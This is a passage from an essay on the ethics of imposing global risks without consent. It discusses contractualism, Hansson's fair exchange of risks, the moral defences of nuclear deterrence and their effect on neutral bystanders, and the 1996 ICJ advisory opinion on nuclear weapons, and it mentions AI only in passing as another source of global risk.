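Thomson also points out that one log on the highway adds little danger, but a general permission to dump debris there adds a lot, which is a good reason for a law against dumping. The small risks from a year of work at one laboratory, or from one AI release, add up in the same way, so defending each one separately is not enough to defend a rule that allows them all.

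### Complaints before and after the outcome

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) defends contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time, so a million people's headaches never outweigh one person's death. This protects the repairman in Hansson's case, but it leaves open how strong a complaint is when the harm may never happen. Ex ante contractualists assess complaints before anyone knows the outcome, and discount each harm by how unlikely the person is to suffer it. Ex post contractualists assess complaints by the harms people will suffer once the outcome is settled.

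Johann Frick (2015) defends a form of the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*. In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless the government vaccinates them. One vaccine will save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. A parent thinking only of her own child might well choose the second vaccine, so beforehand nobody has a strong complaint against it. Afterwards, though, about a thousand children will be dead, and each death grounds a far stronger complaint than any limp would. Ex post contractualists therefore seem committed to choosing the first vaccine.

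Ex post contractualism seems to require grounding aircraft. Sooner or later a plane will kill someone on the ground, and on this view that person's complaint outweighs any passenger's complaint about having to take the train. In *The Luckless and the Doomed*, Holm accepts that the ex post view appears to prohibit many valuable activities, but argues that contractualists can still defend it.

The ex ante view also has problems. Suppose a genetic test shows which thousand children the second vaccine would fail to protect. The death toll is the same, but each of those children now faces certain death and has a decisive complaint. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that who the victims are should not matter in this way. The view also seems to allow too much. If a state used a lottery to pick a few people for lethal medical experiments that would save many more, everyone's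 chance of survival would rise, so nobody could complain beforehand. Frick replies that each step has to be justifiable at the time, and once the lottery has picked a victim, nobody can justify the experiment to her. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises the further difficulty that if everyone had good reason to take the gamble, it is unclear why anyone owes the losers anything. Yet most people think a driver owes something to the pedestrian he injures.

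Critics disagree about the remedy. Korbinian Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* recommends the ex post view. Suikkanen would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. Bastian Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* still discounts complaints by the probability of harm, but uses objective risk, so that ignorance alone does not weaken a complaint. If a child's genes already guarantee that the vaccine will fail, her complaint would be at full strength whether or not anyone has tested her.

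Even the more permissive ex ante view requires that a global risk be justifiable to each person. Someone who bears a substantial risk for little benefit can therefore object, no matter how much other people gain.

### Hansson's fair system of exchange

Hansson reaches his own answer by proposing rules and looking for counterexamples. If a benefit to anyone can justify a risk, the strong can exploit the weak. A rule that counts only benefits to the exposed person would forbid ordinary traffic, because you gain nothing from a stranger's journey. But you and the stranger both gain from a system that lets each of you drive and put the other at risk. The risks exchanged can be different. You may live near a factory whose product you never use, while someone who lives near a distant factory breathes fumes from making something you buy.

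A system can benefit everyone and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class leads a protected life while another does all the dangerous jobs and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. To rule out such systems, his final rule allows a risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that leaves the exposed person better off. The risk-taker must therefore give good reasons for exposing that particular person, not just show that the risk is worthwhile overall.

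Hansson calls the proposal preliminary, and its vaguest word is "system". If the system is the whole of industrial society, almost any new risk could count as part of a beneficial system, because most people are better off in an industrial society than they would be outside any society. On a stricter reading, the test is whether each person is better off with the new risk and its benefits than in the same society without them. This seems closer to Hansson's purpose, since on the broader reading the benefits of a vaccine could help to justify an unrelated weapon.

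Reciprocity also fails to cover some people. Nozick said of an earlier proposal by Charles Fried that a child killed by a car before she is old enough to drive never gets her side of the bargain. Future generations will live with the carbon dioxide people emit today but cannot impose any risk on them in return.

### From informed consent to collective consent

Individual consent is easier to apply in medicine than to global risks. A surgeon needs a competent patient's permission even if every doctor favours the operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts this veto, held by a single non-expert, with democratic decisions. The veto is workable in medicine because a patient who refuses surgery does not stop anyone else from having it. *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld 2006) names scale as one of the most prominent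 differences between medicine and technology. Nobody can opt out of the risk of nuclear winter while her neighbours accept it, so one person's refusal must either end nuclear deterrence for everyone or fail to protect her.

Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent cannot be applied to large projects, because nobody can say precisely who is affected and giving each of those people a veto is unrealistic. Häggström quotes his objection that anything less than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and so is not informed consent. Hansson's most important reason is that informed consent concerns a finished proposal, which people can only accept or refuse. He thinks they should take part earlier, while there is still time to develop alternatives.

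Collective consent could replace individual consent. This would be a decision that binds everyone, reached through a fair procedure in which those exposed can take part directly or through representatives. Häggström's election is one version, and a treaty between all the exposed countries would be another. If Hansson is right about participation, either would have to offer more than a yes or no, such as a choice between a fast project, a slower one and none. Even then, a majority could vote to put most of the danger on a minority, so collective consent also needs some protection for individuals, such as Hansson's requirement of fair shares.

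### One in a million, eight billion times

Suppose a new technology gives each of the 8 billion people alive a one-in-a-million chance of death. If the risks are independent, as with a rare allergic reaction, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

Suppose each of 8 billion people faces an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, and the actual number will be very close to that. The standard deviation is about √8,000, or 89, so there is more than a 99.9% chance of between 7,700 and 8,300 deaths. Suppose instead that there is a single one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The expected number is still 8,000, but the actual number will be either zero, with a probability of 99.9999%, or 8 billion.

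Anyone who counts only expected deaths among living people must treat these cases alike. Häggström, who does the same calculation for an AI model, calls 8,000 "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He still hesitates to base a prohibition on that figure alone, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The cases differ once future people are counted, because the shared catastrophe would prevent all of them from existing. Häggström cites Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 future people on Earth, which raises that catastrophe's expected loss from 8,000 lives to 10 billion.

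Some people also think a single disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of preferring a 1-in-1,000 chance of one death to a 1-in-100,000 chance of fifty, even though the second option has half the expected deaths. Someone with that preference will want to avoid the shared catastrophe even without counting future people.

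Ex ante contractualists treat the independent risks and the shared risk alike, since each person faces a one-in-a-million risk either way. For ex post contractualists the cases differ, because the independent risks will almost certainly leave thousands of people with the gravest possible complaint, while the shared risk will almost certainly leave nobody with one. If they discount complaints by the chance that anyone will have them, they must object about a million times more strongly to the independent risks than to the shared risk of killing everyone. If they do not discount, they must forbid both, along with anything else that might kill someone. Both results are hard to accept. Thomson's distinction between harm and risk also separates the cases, because the independent risks will almost certainly infringe thousands of claims against harm and the shared risk will almost certainly infringe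 none.

Nozick's and Hansson's theories give reasons to worry more about the shared risk, because the catastrophe would leave no survivors and no system of exchange to make the risk fair. After 8,000 scattered deaths, the survivors could still compensate the bereaved, find the fault and withdraw the technology.

Deaths from hotter weather resemble the case of independent risks, because they come in large and fairly predictable numbers. Nuclear war, a laboratory pandemic and a loss of control over AI are closer to the case of a shared risk. An objection to emissions based on the certainty that people will die may therefore apply with much less force to these other risks.

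### Conditions for imposing a risk

Most of these theories nevertheless support four conditions for imposing a risk on people who have not individually consented:

1. The people exposed benefit enough to outweigh their own risk. Hansson requires this, ex ante contractualists require something close to it, and Nozick's compensation is one way to arrange it. Expected-value reasoning is the exception, because a large enough gain to other people will do.
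2. The risk is reciprocal. Those who impose it bear comparable risks themselves, and allow others the same freedom. This comes mainly from Hansson, though a contractualist could reasonably reject a principle that gave some people a freedom to endanger others and denied it to everyone else.
3. No safer alternative would bring a similar benefit. This has the widest support, since even a pure calculation of expected value favours the safer option. It is also the condition that Hansson's neighbours of a polluting factory could most easily use, because they need only point to a cleaner process that costs about the same.
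4. The people exposed have a voice in the decision, whoever exactly is entitled to one. Hansson supports this directly. Nozick supplies another reason when he says that the best way to find a fair price for crossing someone's boundary is to negotiate with him first.

None of these conditions sets a maximum probability. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because he hopes AI might save humanity from other dangers. That possible benefit explains why he would accept the risk, but it doesn't justify imposing it on someone who would accept only 0.01%.

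## Moral defences of nuclear deterrence and the case of third parties

Of the three precedents, nuclear deterrence has the most developed moral defence. Its defenders can concede that nobody asked the world's permission, and argue that deterrence makes the people exposed to its risks safer overall and that they have no safer alternative. But an American gets some protection from her country's warheads, while a Zambian has no nuclear-armed protector and could still starve after a nuclear war between other countries. An argument that justifies the risk to the American may not justify it to the Zambian.

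### The case for keeping the weapons

Defenders of nuclear deterrence argue first that it has helped prevent war. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) argues that deterrence has contributed to the longest period without war between great powers in the four centuries of the modern state system. He compares nuclear weapons to a crystal ball, because leaders today know what a nuclear war would do to them. The leaders of August 1914 might not have gone to war if they could have seen 1918, with tens of millions dead and four empires destroyed. It is uncertain how much this foresight explains the absence of war. Rendall cites several scholars who doubt that the weapons made war much less likely, among them John Mueller, who called them essentially irrelevant to the stability of the postwar world.

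People who wish the bomb had never been invented may still think it dangerous for one country to give it up alone. Nye argues that unilateral disarmament could embolden aggressors, and that a country that chose to be "red rather than dead", as Cold War disarmers put it, could end up both. Rendall thinks deterrence exploits later generations, but he doubts that even a joint agreement to disarm would be reliable. In a crisis, both sides might race to rebuild their arsenals with improvised controls, and whichever thought it was ahead might strike first. Scott Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, finds this less alarming, because states with strong conventional forces could still punish the first state to rearm and fire. But he also opposes unilateral American disarmament.

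If these claims are true, they give the American a good reason to accept the risk, because her country would face the aggressor. The Zambian has less reason to accept it, since nobody is deterring an attack on Zambia.

### Intending what it would be wrong to do

If an enemy attacked anyway, carrying out the threat to retaliate would probably be wrong. By then deterrence would have failed, and firing back would kill millions of civilians to little purpose. Many critics conclude that the intention to retaliate is already wrong, even if nobody ever acts on it. Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, disagrees. He describes "special deterrent situations", in which the defender correctly believes four things:

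1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the attack comes. The enemy would probably see through a bluff.
2. The intention would very likely prevent the attack.
3. So much harm is at stake that a calculation of expected value strongly favours having the intention.
4. If the attack came anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

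Kavka argues that in such a situation it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also changes what the enemy does, and if it succeeds, the occasion to act on it never arises. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains* (1984), describes two ways to avoid this paradox. Anthony Kenny concluded that forming the intention is wrong, and David Gauthier concluded that carrying it out is right. Kavka also draws a second awkward conclusion, that a fully rational and good leader could not form the intention, because she would know she had conclusive reasons never to act on it.

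Kavka limits his argument to cases where the disaster to be prevented is itself a grave injustice and the risk of having to commit the evil act is small. He expects few real cases, because bluffing will usually look promising, but he thinks the superpowers' balance of terror may be one. Whether its risk is small enough depends on the period considered, since the median specialist's estimate of 0.24% a year adds up to 11% to 12% over 50 years.

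The argument is also a weaker justification to the Zambian than to the American. Kavka acknowledges that retaliation would kill innocent people in other nations and might destroy the human race, and his calculation includes those deaths. But the calculation can favour deterrence even if people in neutral countries gain nothing from it. In that case, the argument shows at most that the leader's intention is permissible, and gives the Zambian no reason of her own to accept the danger.

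In *Deterrence and Deontology*, Jeff McMahan (1985) opposes nuclear deterrence but argues that critics are wrong to focus on intentions. If the ban on wrongful intentions is absolute, running a successful deterrent is as wrong as using the weapons, which he finds absurd. If the ban is not absolute, peace and freedom might outweigh it. He illustrates the mistake with two imaginary countries. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have scruples and leave the question open, but they might still fire under pressure. Only Sinceria's leaders have the forbidden intention, but Incertia is more likely to be attacked, because its enemy senses the doubt, and on balance more likely to use its weapons.

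McMahan proposes a different principle: other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, and wrong to support a policy that risks such an act in one's own name. Citizens of a nuclear-armed democracy who support deterrence authorise a risk of mass killing, and McMahan doubts that they can do this in good conscience even to protect their own lives and liberty. He allows that this objection could be outweighed if abandoning deterrence would have much worse consequences. Because his principle concerns what the American may support, it does not directly address the position of the Zambian, who might be killed without having authorised anything.

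### How much safer deterrence has to be

In 1982 the philosopher Douglas Lackey tried to compare those consequences. He summarises the calculation in *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985). He estimated that a war between two nuclear-armed sides would kill at least 15 times as many people as a nuclear attack on an America that had disarmed. Suppose the one-sided attack would kill *N* people, and call its probability under disarmament *p*. If *q* is the probability of a two-sided war under deterrence, deterrence costs fewer expected lives only if

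15*N* × *q* < *N* × *p*, or *q* < *p*/15.

If a disarmed United States had a 15% chance of suffering a nuclear attack, for example, deterrence would save lives in expectation only if it kept the chance of a two-sided war below 1%. Lackey did not believe that deterrence reduced the danger that much, so he concluded that it failed even by this standard.

The calculation treats the number of lives saved or lost as the main test of a policy, but many people would accept some risk to their lives to avoid conquest or blackmail. Lackey considered conquest and blackmail elsewhere but thought them secondary. Kavka and Russell Hardin published criticisms in 1983.

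Lackey's ratio also depends on whose deaths one counts, so the same policy can be good for an American and terrible for the Zambian. The American might be about as likely to die in a one-sided attack on her country as in a two-sided war. If so, deterrence benefits her if it makes an attack even slightly less likely. For the Zambian, the ratio could be far above 15. A two-sided war might starve her, while an attack on a disarmed America might leave her unharmed, especially if Rendall is right that an enemy would use only a few weapons against a country that could not fire back.

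McMahan (1986) argued for unilateral American disarmament combined with non-nuclear defence. One of his premises was that it can be worth making a bad outcome somewhat more likely to make a very bad one less likely. For Americans, the bad outcome was Soviet domination. This trade would have been easier to accept in countries where an American defeat would have changed little.

### What the nuclear states owe to bystanders

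Some people hold the citizens of an aggressor state partly responsible for what their leaders do. Gerald Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, points out that even the broadest notion of collective responsibility cannot cover the citizens of other countries who would suffer from fallout or nuclear winter. Therefore, no version of self-defence against an aggressor justifies endangering them.

We allow drivers to endanger one another because the risk is reciprocal, but people in states without nuclear weapons bear a risk that they cannot impose in return, and the nuclear-armed states work hard to stop them from acquiring the means to do so. Lackey notes that the states practising deterrence in 1985 had only 33% of the world's population. With India and Pakistan among them, the nuclear-armed states now have nearly half. Lackey also rejects the suggestion that the United States made its contribution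 to everyone's safety by not starting preventive wars, saying that a driver earns no special credit for staying sober.

Lackey also compared the size of the two risks. If a nuclear winter killed 200 million people outside the United States, American drivers, killing 20,000 people a year, would take 10,000 years to kill as many. He thought nobody could honestly believe that superpower deterrence would last that long without a catastrophe.

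Governments have special duties to their own citizens, but Rendall argues that these duties may not entitle them to protect their citizens by putting neutral countries at risk. He compares a government to a trustee, who must not give a child's trust fund to charity but must not enlarge it by embezzling from another child either.

### Whether neutral countries gain from the peace

Defenders can reply that neutral countries gain protection in return for the risk, because great-power wars spread. Germany invaded the neutral Netherlands and Norway in 1940. In 1943 about 3 million people starved in Bengal, whose inhabitants had no say in entering the war. According to Weiner (2023), the US government's Nuclear Posture Review credits deterrence with a significant decline in deaths from war. If that is right, many of the people deterrence saved live outside the nuclear states.

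Any reduction in the risk of conventional world war has to be weighed against the risk of a nuclear war that would kill far more people. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, or roughly 3% of humanity. The worst US–Russian war that Xia and colleagues modelled would kill more than 60%. If neutral countries lost people at these average rates, their citizens would be about 20 times more likely to die in the nuclear war than in the conventional one. Deterrence would benefit them only if it cut the risk of a conventional world war by at least 20 percentage points for each point it added to the risk of that nuclear war.

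Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 50% chance of a conventional world war this century, and that deterrence removes it entirely. Neutral citizens should then accept up to a 2.5% chance of the worst nuclear war. The median specialist's estimate implies about a 21% chance over a century of a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people. If one such war in ten were as bad as the worst estimate, and the others harmed no neutrals, the risk would be 2.1%, just within the limit. If it were one in five, the risk would exceed the limit and deterrence would leave neutral citizens worse off. If the fires produced much less soot than Xia and colleagues assumed, deterrence would leave them much better off. Because all these numbers are uncertain, the reply could be correct, but nobody has shown that it is.

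Some neutrals also gain much more from deterrence than others. A small country between two rival powers has more to fear from a conventional war than a remote country does. But deterrence can shield an aggressor as well as its possible victims, and peace between great powers can leave a country without protection. Nye notes that Russia has used nuclear threats to try to deter Western responses to its invasions of Ukraine.

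Even if neutrals gain from deterrence as a whole, they could reasonably ask for a less dangerous version. Rendall argues that Russia and the United States should cut their arsenals to about 200 warheads each. He reasons that if deterrence works as its supporters say, this should be at least as stable as the present balance, since 15 warheads could kill as many Russians as died in the Second World War. Cuts on that scale might still leave neutrals in great danger. India and Pakistan have arsenals of roughly that size, and Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between them could kill more than 2 billion people. But the present world total of about 12,187 warheads is far harder to justify to neutrals than a few hundred would be, because the extra weapons may add little to the peace that neutrals benefit from.

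### Future generations and the long run

Rendall (2021), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that third parties would suffer most of the damage from a major nuclear war, and calls continued reliance on large arsenals "ethically indefensible". Rendall is mainly concerned with future generations, the largest group of third parties, who like the others have no vote. The benefits of deterrence are immediate, but the harms will most likely come later. Deterrence can therefore be a good bet for each generation even though its descendants will suffer if it eventually fails. Rendall asks what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be born in 1960, 2400 or 3700, and answers that they would never agree to rely on thousands of nuclear weapons.

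Nye replies that future people will want liberty as well as life, and that we owe them roughly equal access to both, not a world without risk. Rendall asks whether twelfth-century crusaders with nuclear weapons would have had the right to risk a holocaust to keep Jerusalem Christian. People in the distant future may not share our priorities, just as we do not share the crusaders'. This is a good reason to be modest about which values are worth a global risk. It is a less persuasive objection to taking such a risk to prevent conquest or tyranny, which people in almost any century would have reason to fear.

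Rendall also relies on the claim that deterrence must eventually fail if states depend on it for ever. Nye objects that nuclear risks are not like repeated coin flips. The Cuban missile crisis frightened leaders in 1962, and so made war less likely in 1963. But even if each year's risk depends on what happened before, the total still approaches certainty unless the yearly risks keep shrinking fast enough. Nye cites a calculation from 1985 by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the risk starts at 1% a year and each year falls to 80% of its previous level, the total for all time is

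1% + 0.8% + 0.64% + … = 1% / (1 − 0.8) = 5%.

Rendall thought it optimistic to expect such steady progress, and it has not happened. On Garwin's path, the risk in 2026 would be about one in a million. Even the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.05% a year is almost 500 times higher.

Rendall's argument is much weaker if deterrence is temporary. A few decades of risk while states find a way to live without the weapons could be in the interest of later generations too. The moral case for deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether the states that practise it are trying to reduce their reliance on it.

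### The conditions its defenders attach

In their 1983 letter *The Challenge of Peace*, the US Catholic bishops made this condition explicit, holding that it is wrong to intend to kill innocent people as part of a deterrence strategy. They also doubted that American plans were moral even if no missile was aimed at civilians as such, because the harm would be disproportionate. Yet they declined to recommend unilateral disarmament, and gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" as a transitional strategy toward disarmament. McMahan finds this combination unstable. He argues that the bishops would never give a strictly conditioned acceptance to burning cities, so they cannot really have thought that intending to do it was just as wrong.

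The philosopher Barrie Paskins defended a similar compromise, in which the West would make deep unilateral cuts in its arsenals rather than disarm immediately. He compared deterrence to an adulterous affair with someone who might kill herself if it ended suddenly. The affair is wrong, but it would also be wrong to end it abruptly.

Nye, who had overseen nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, wrote *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) partly because he had wondered whether his own work was justified. In 2023 he again concluded that acceptance of deterrence "must be conditional". He would limit deterrence to self-defence, including the defence of allies. Governments would also have to minimise harm to innocent people, reduce the near-term risk of war, rely less on nuclear weapons over time and never treat them as normal. Sagan's conditions are stricter. He would rule out attacks on civilians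 even in reprisal, nuclear strikes on targets that conventional weapons could destroy, and nuclear threats to deter anything other than a nuclear attack. He also insists on good-faith work towards disarmament, and compares relying on deterrence to walking across thin ice.

Sagan's rules could help bystanders, since fewer cities would be destroyed if every side obeyed them. But many military targets are near cities, and Rendall points out that crews can retarget missiles within seconds. *Is Nuclear Deterrence Ethical and Legal?* adds that a nuclear war that spares civilians sounds less frightening and may therefore be more likely. Nuclear weapons deter only if a state might use them, but making them easier to use increases the danger, which Nye calls the usability paradox. Joan Rohlfing (2023), in *The Myth of “Just” Nuclear Deterrence*, rejects the idea of a just deterrent altogether, citing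 the potential harm to all of humanity.

Some defenders are less apologetic. Matthew Kroenig (2018) has argued that the American nuclear arsenal may have done more moral good over the previous 70 years than anything else. New Paradigms Forum's *Russia, China, and the Challenges of Asymmetry in Nuclear Ethics* calls deterring war a moral imperative and makes "no apologies" for using nuclear weapons to do it, but bases this on "the present strategic environment", so that defence too could lapse if circumstances changed.

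States have only partly met the defenders' conditions. There are far fewer warheads today than at the Cold War peak, which Nye puts at some 50,000. But the nuclear states are modernising their arsenals, and the latest review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. An editorial in the Intergenerational Justice Review (2025) suggests that the thousands of remaining warheads and the erosion of arms control may look profoundly unjust to future generations. By the bishops' standard, deterrence is no longer justified if the transition stops, even if international law permits it.

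The conditions also limit who can cite deterrence as a precedent. Nye and Rendall defend keeping some weapons mainly because states already have them and cannot safely disarm alone. Neither thinks this entitles other states to build their own. Nye wants to strengthen the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Rendall thinks states without nuclear weapons should renounce them even if that leaves them more vulnerable to blackmail or conquest. A company that creates a new global risk is in this respect more like a state seeking its first bomb than one that already has an arsenal. To use the necessity defence, it would have to show that rivals would impose the risk anyway and that stopping alone would make matters worse. It would also have to be reducing the danger over time.

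## Legal challenges to nuclear weapons by states that do not have them

Governments without nuclear weapons have said which parts of the nuclear order they accept and which they challenge, whereas philosophers have to work out what a Zambian would agree to. These governments have stated their positions in treaties, in votes at the United Nations and before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states.

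### How a practice becomes law

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but customary law binds every state except, on the usual view, any that objected persistently while the rule was forming. A customary rule requires a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, their belief that the law requires or permits the practice. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but this is not customary law because nobody thinks the law requires it. Foreign ambassadors' freedom from arrest was customary law before governments signed a general treaty on the subject, because governments had followed the practice for centuries and believed they had no right to arrest ambassadors.

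Opinio juris, a state's belief that the law requires or permits its conduct, is harder to establish than the conduct itself. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but this may be because states think it would be illegal, because their leaders have been afraid to, or because no occasion has arisen. Similarly, other states have lived with nuclear arsenals for decades, either because they regard them as lawful or because they have no means of removing them, so their conduct alone does not show whether they consent or merely acquiesce.

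### What states agreed to in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the best candidate for actual consent. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament.

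According to the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), some states argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accepted the nuclear arsenals of five states, and so recognised that those states may sometimes lawfully use them. They also cited promises that the five made in 1995 not to use nuclear weapons against NPT parties that had none. All except China kept an exception for a state that attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power. Such promises would have been pointless if every use was already illegal. The Court noted that when nuclear states attached similar reservations to treaties creating nuclear-free zones in Latin America and the South Pacific, neither the members of those zones nor the Security Council objected.

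This is a serious argument, and the extension of the NPT in 1995 strengthens it. The treaty's original term was 25 years. When that term ended, the parties could have let the treaty lapse or renewed it for a limited period, but they extended it indefinitely without a vote.

Non-nuclear states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accepted much less than deterrence as it exists today. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so signing the treaty did not mean consenting to four of the nine current arsenals. Signatories accepted the other five subject to the Article VI duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Refusing to sign would have left those five in place and perhaps led to a dozen more. A signature is therefore good evidence that a government preferred five nuclear states to twenty, but little evidence of whether it would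 have preferred none.

A government may stay in the NPT even if it is dissatisfied with how the nuclear states have kept their side. A state can normally suspend its own obligations under a treaty when another party seriously breaches it. Under the NPT, that would leave the state free again to build nuclear weapons, which most parties do not want.

### The questions put to the Court in 1996

The World Health Organization first asked the ICJ about nuclear weapons in 1993, but the Court declined to answer because it lacked jurisdiction over that request. In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the broader question of whether international law ever permits a state to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The resolution making this request was contentious and passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions.

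The Court agreed to give an advisory opinion, a non-binding statement of the law of the kind it later gave on climate change in 2025. Twenty-eight states sent written statements, from the United States and Russia to Nauru and Samoa. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a summary of the opinion, gives the judges' votes on each part of their reply:

- **A, unanimous:** neither custom nor treaty specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons.
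- **B, eleven to three:** neither custom nor treaty comprehensively and universally prohibits it.
- **C, unanimous:** a nuclear threat or attack is unlawful if it breaks the UN Charter's ban on force and does not qualify as self-defence.
- **D, unanimous:** it should also comply with the law of armed conflict and with treaties on nuclear weapons.
- **E, seven to seven, decided by the President's casting vote:** the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but the Court could not conclude whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.
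- **F, unanimous:** states have an obligation to pursue, and bring to a conclusion, negotiations on nuclear disarmament.

Paragraphs A and B favour the nuclear states in practice, although they appear balanced. The Court observed that states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them, and that no weapon needs specific authorisation to be lawful. A nuclear state therefore does not have to show that anybody accepted its arsenal, while its opponents have to prove a ban. This reverses the burden of proof in Hansson's moral theory. It also means that most of the world could have objected to nuclear weapons in 1996 without there being a ban.

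### The seven-to-seven split

Judges on both sides of the tied vote on paragraph E considered the threat or use of nuclear weapons at least generally unlawful. Three of the seven who voted against it, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, had also voted against paragraph B because they believed that a complete prohibition already existed. Together with the seven who voted for paragraph E, they made up ten of the fourteen judges. The British judge Rosalyn Higgins also voted against paragraph E, and complained that the Court had failed to answer the central question.

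That question matters because nuclear states say their weapons are for emergencies. But those states had claimed a right to use nuclear weapons against an armed attack that threatened their "vital security interests", which is broader than the emergency the Court left open, because a country's vital interests can be at stake when its survival is not. The opinion is also unclear about whether a state could use nuclear weapons to defend an ally. Its reasoning refers to a state acting when "its very survival" is in danger, while paragraph E refers to the survival of "a State", which could mean another state.

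The United Kingdom gave the Court examples of nuclear attacks that would kill relatively few civilians, such as a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas or troops in a sparsely populated area. The Court replied that none of the states defending limited use had specified the circumstances that would justify it or shown that it would not escalate. Even if the British examples were lawful, they would do little to justify the risk to bystanders, because a single explosion at sea would not start the city fires that Xia and colleagues expect to cause famine.

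Nobody argued before the Court that nuclear weapons were exempt from the law of war. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all accepted that it applied, though they disputed the implications. The judges thought that using nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules protecting civilians, but they did not have enough information to conclude that every use would break those rules. They also held that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. The law therefore does not recognize Kavka's idea that it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do, and no state at the hearings argued that it should.

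### Why the Court would not rule on deterrence

In paragraph 67 the Court came closest to addressing whether the world accepts deterrence. Opponents of nuclear weapons had argued that fifty years without nuclear war showed an opinio juris against using them. Defenders answered that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons, and that circumstances justifying their use had fortunately not arisen. The Court found states "profoundly divided" over this and could not find an opinio juris. It declined to rule on the policy of deterrence, noting only that a number of states had practised it and still did.

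The opponents lost because states were too deeply divided for a customary ban to form. But it is just as hard to find evidence in paragraph 67 of the opinion that states generally believed deterrence was lawful. A defender of the argument from precedent can cite the opinion to show that international law contained no universal ban on the weapons, but not to show that states had approved of them.

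The opponents also cited a series of General Assembly resolutions, adopted since 1961, declaring that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter. The Court said that such resolutions can help prove a customary rule even though they are not binding, but that too many states had voted against these ones or abstained. It added that the 1961 resolution reasoned from general rules of war to a conclusion about nuclear weapons, which would have been unnecessary if a specific rule had existed. The states relying on the resolutions could answer that they were applying existing law to a new weapon rather than claiming to have made new law, just as a court can convict someone of murder with a new poison without finding a rule about that poison.

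The Court did accept that the yearly votes showed that a very large part of the world wanted a ban. It described a tension between a "nascent" opinio juris and the "still strong adherence" to deterrence.

The Chinese judge Shi Jiuyong voted for the whole reply, but in *Declaration of Judge Shi* he objected to giving deterrence this much weight. He was particularly troubled that, just before its conclusion on self-defence, the Court said it could not ignore a practice to which an "appreciable section" of the international community had adhered. Shi argued that deterrence is a policy some nuclear states use in their dealings with others, and that the law should regulate that policy, not be adjusted to suit it. He also pointed out that the "appreciable section" consisted of certain nuclear states and the allies under their protection, which were powerful but by no means a large proportion of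 the more than 185 states, all of them legally equal.

The argument about policy seems to me the weaker half if taken alone, since nearly all state practice begins as somebody's policy.

The coastal states that first claimed wide fishing zones were pursuing their own interests, yet their claims became law. Shi's point about numbers is more persuasive. A small, powerful minority can stop a universal ban from forming, but its practice cannot show that states in general accept deterrence.

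The ICJ held in 1969 that the practice behind a customary rule should include that of states whose interests the rule specially affects. The United States argued that for nuclear weapons these are the states that own them, so no rule could form over their objection, however many other states supported it. Judge Shahabuddeen replied in his dissent that the test is who would suffer from the weapons' use, and that a weapon able to destroy every state affects all of them equally. If he is right, Zambia's opinion counts for as much as that of the United States. His test fits the purpose of the doctrine at least as well as the American one, because a state has no greater interest than its population's survival.

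### The neutral countries' claim

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, made the most direct argument on behalf of countries that stay out of a war. The law of neutrality protects these countries and traditionally forbids armies to enter their territory. Nauru argued that it applies equally to damage that crosses a border after a weapon explodes in a country at war. On that reading, fallout or soot that ruined a neutral country's harvest could violate the law even if every bomb fell on a lawful target.

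The International Court of Justice agreed that the principle of neutrality applies to all international armed conflicts, whatever the weapons. But it qualified the principle with the phrase "whatever its content" and never decided whether it covers damage that nuclear weapons cause in neutral states. The Court's final reply does not mention neutrality by name. The strongest legal claim that a third party could make against deterrence therefore remains undecided.

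### The Marshall Islands cases

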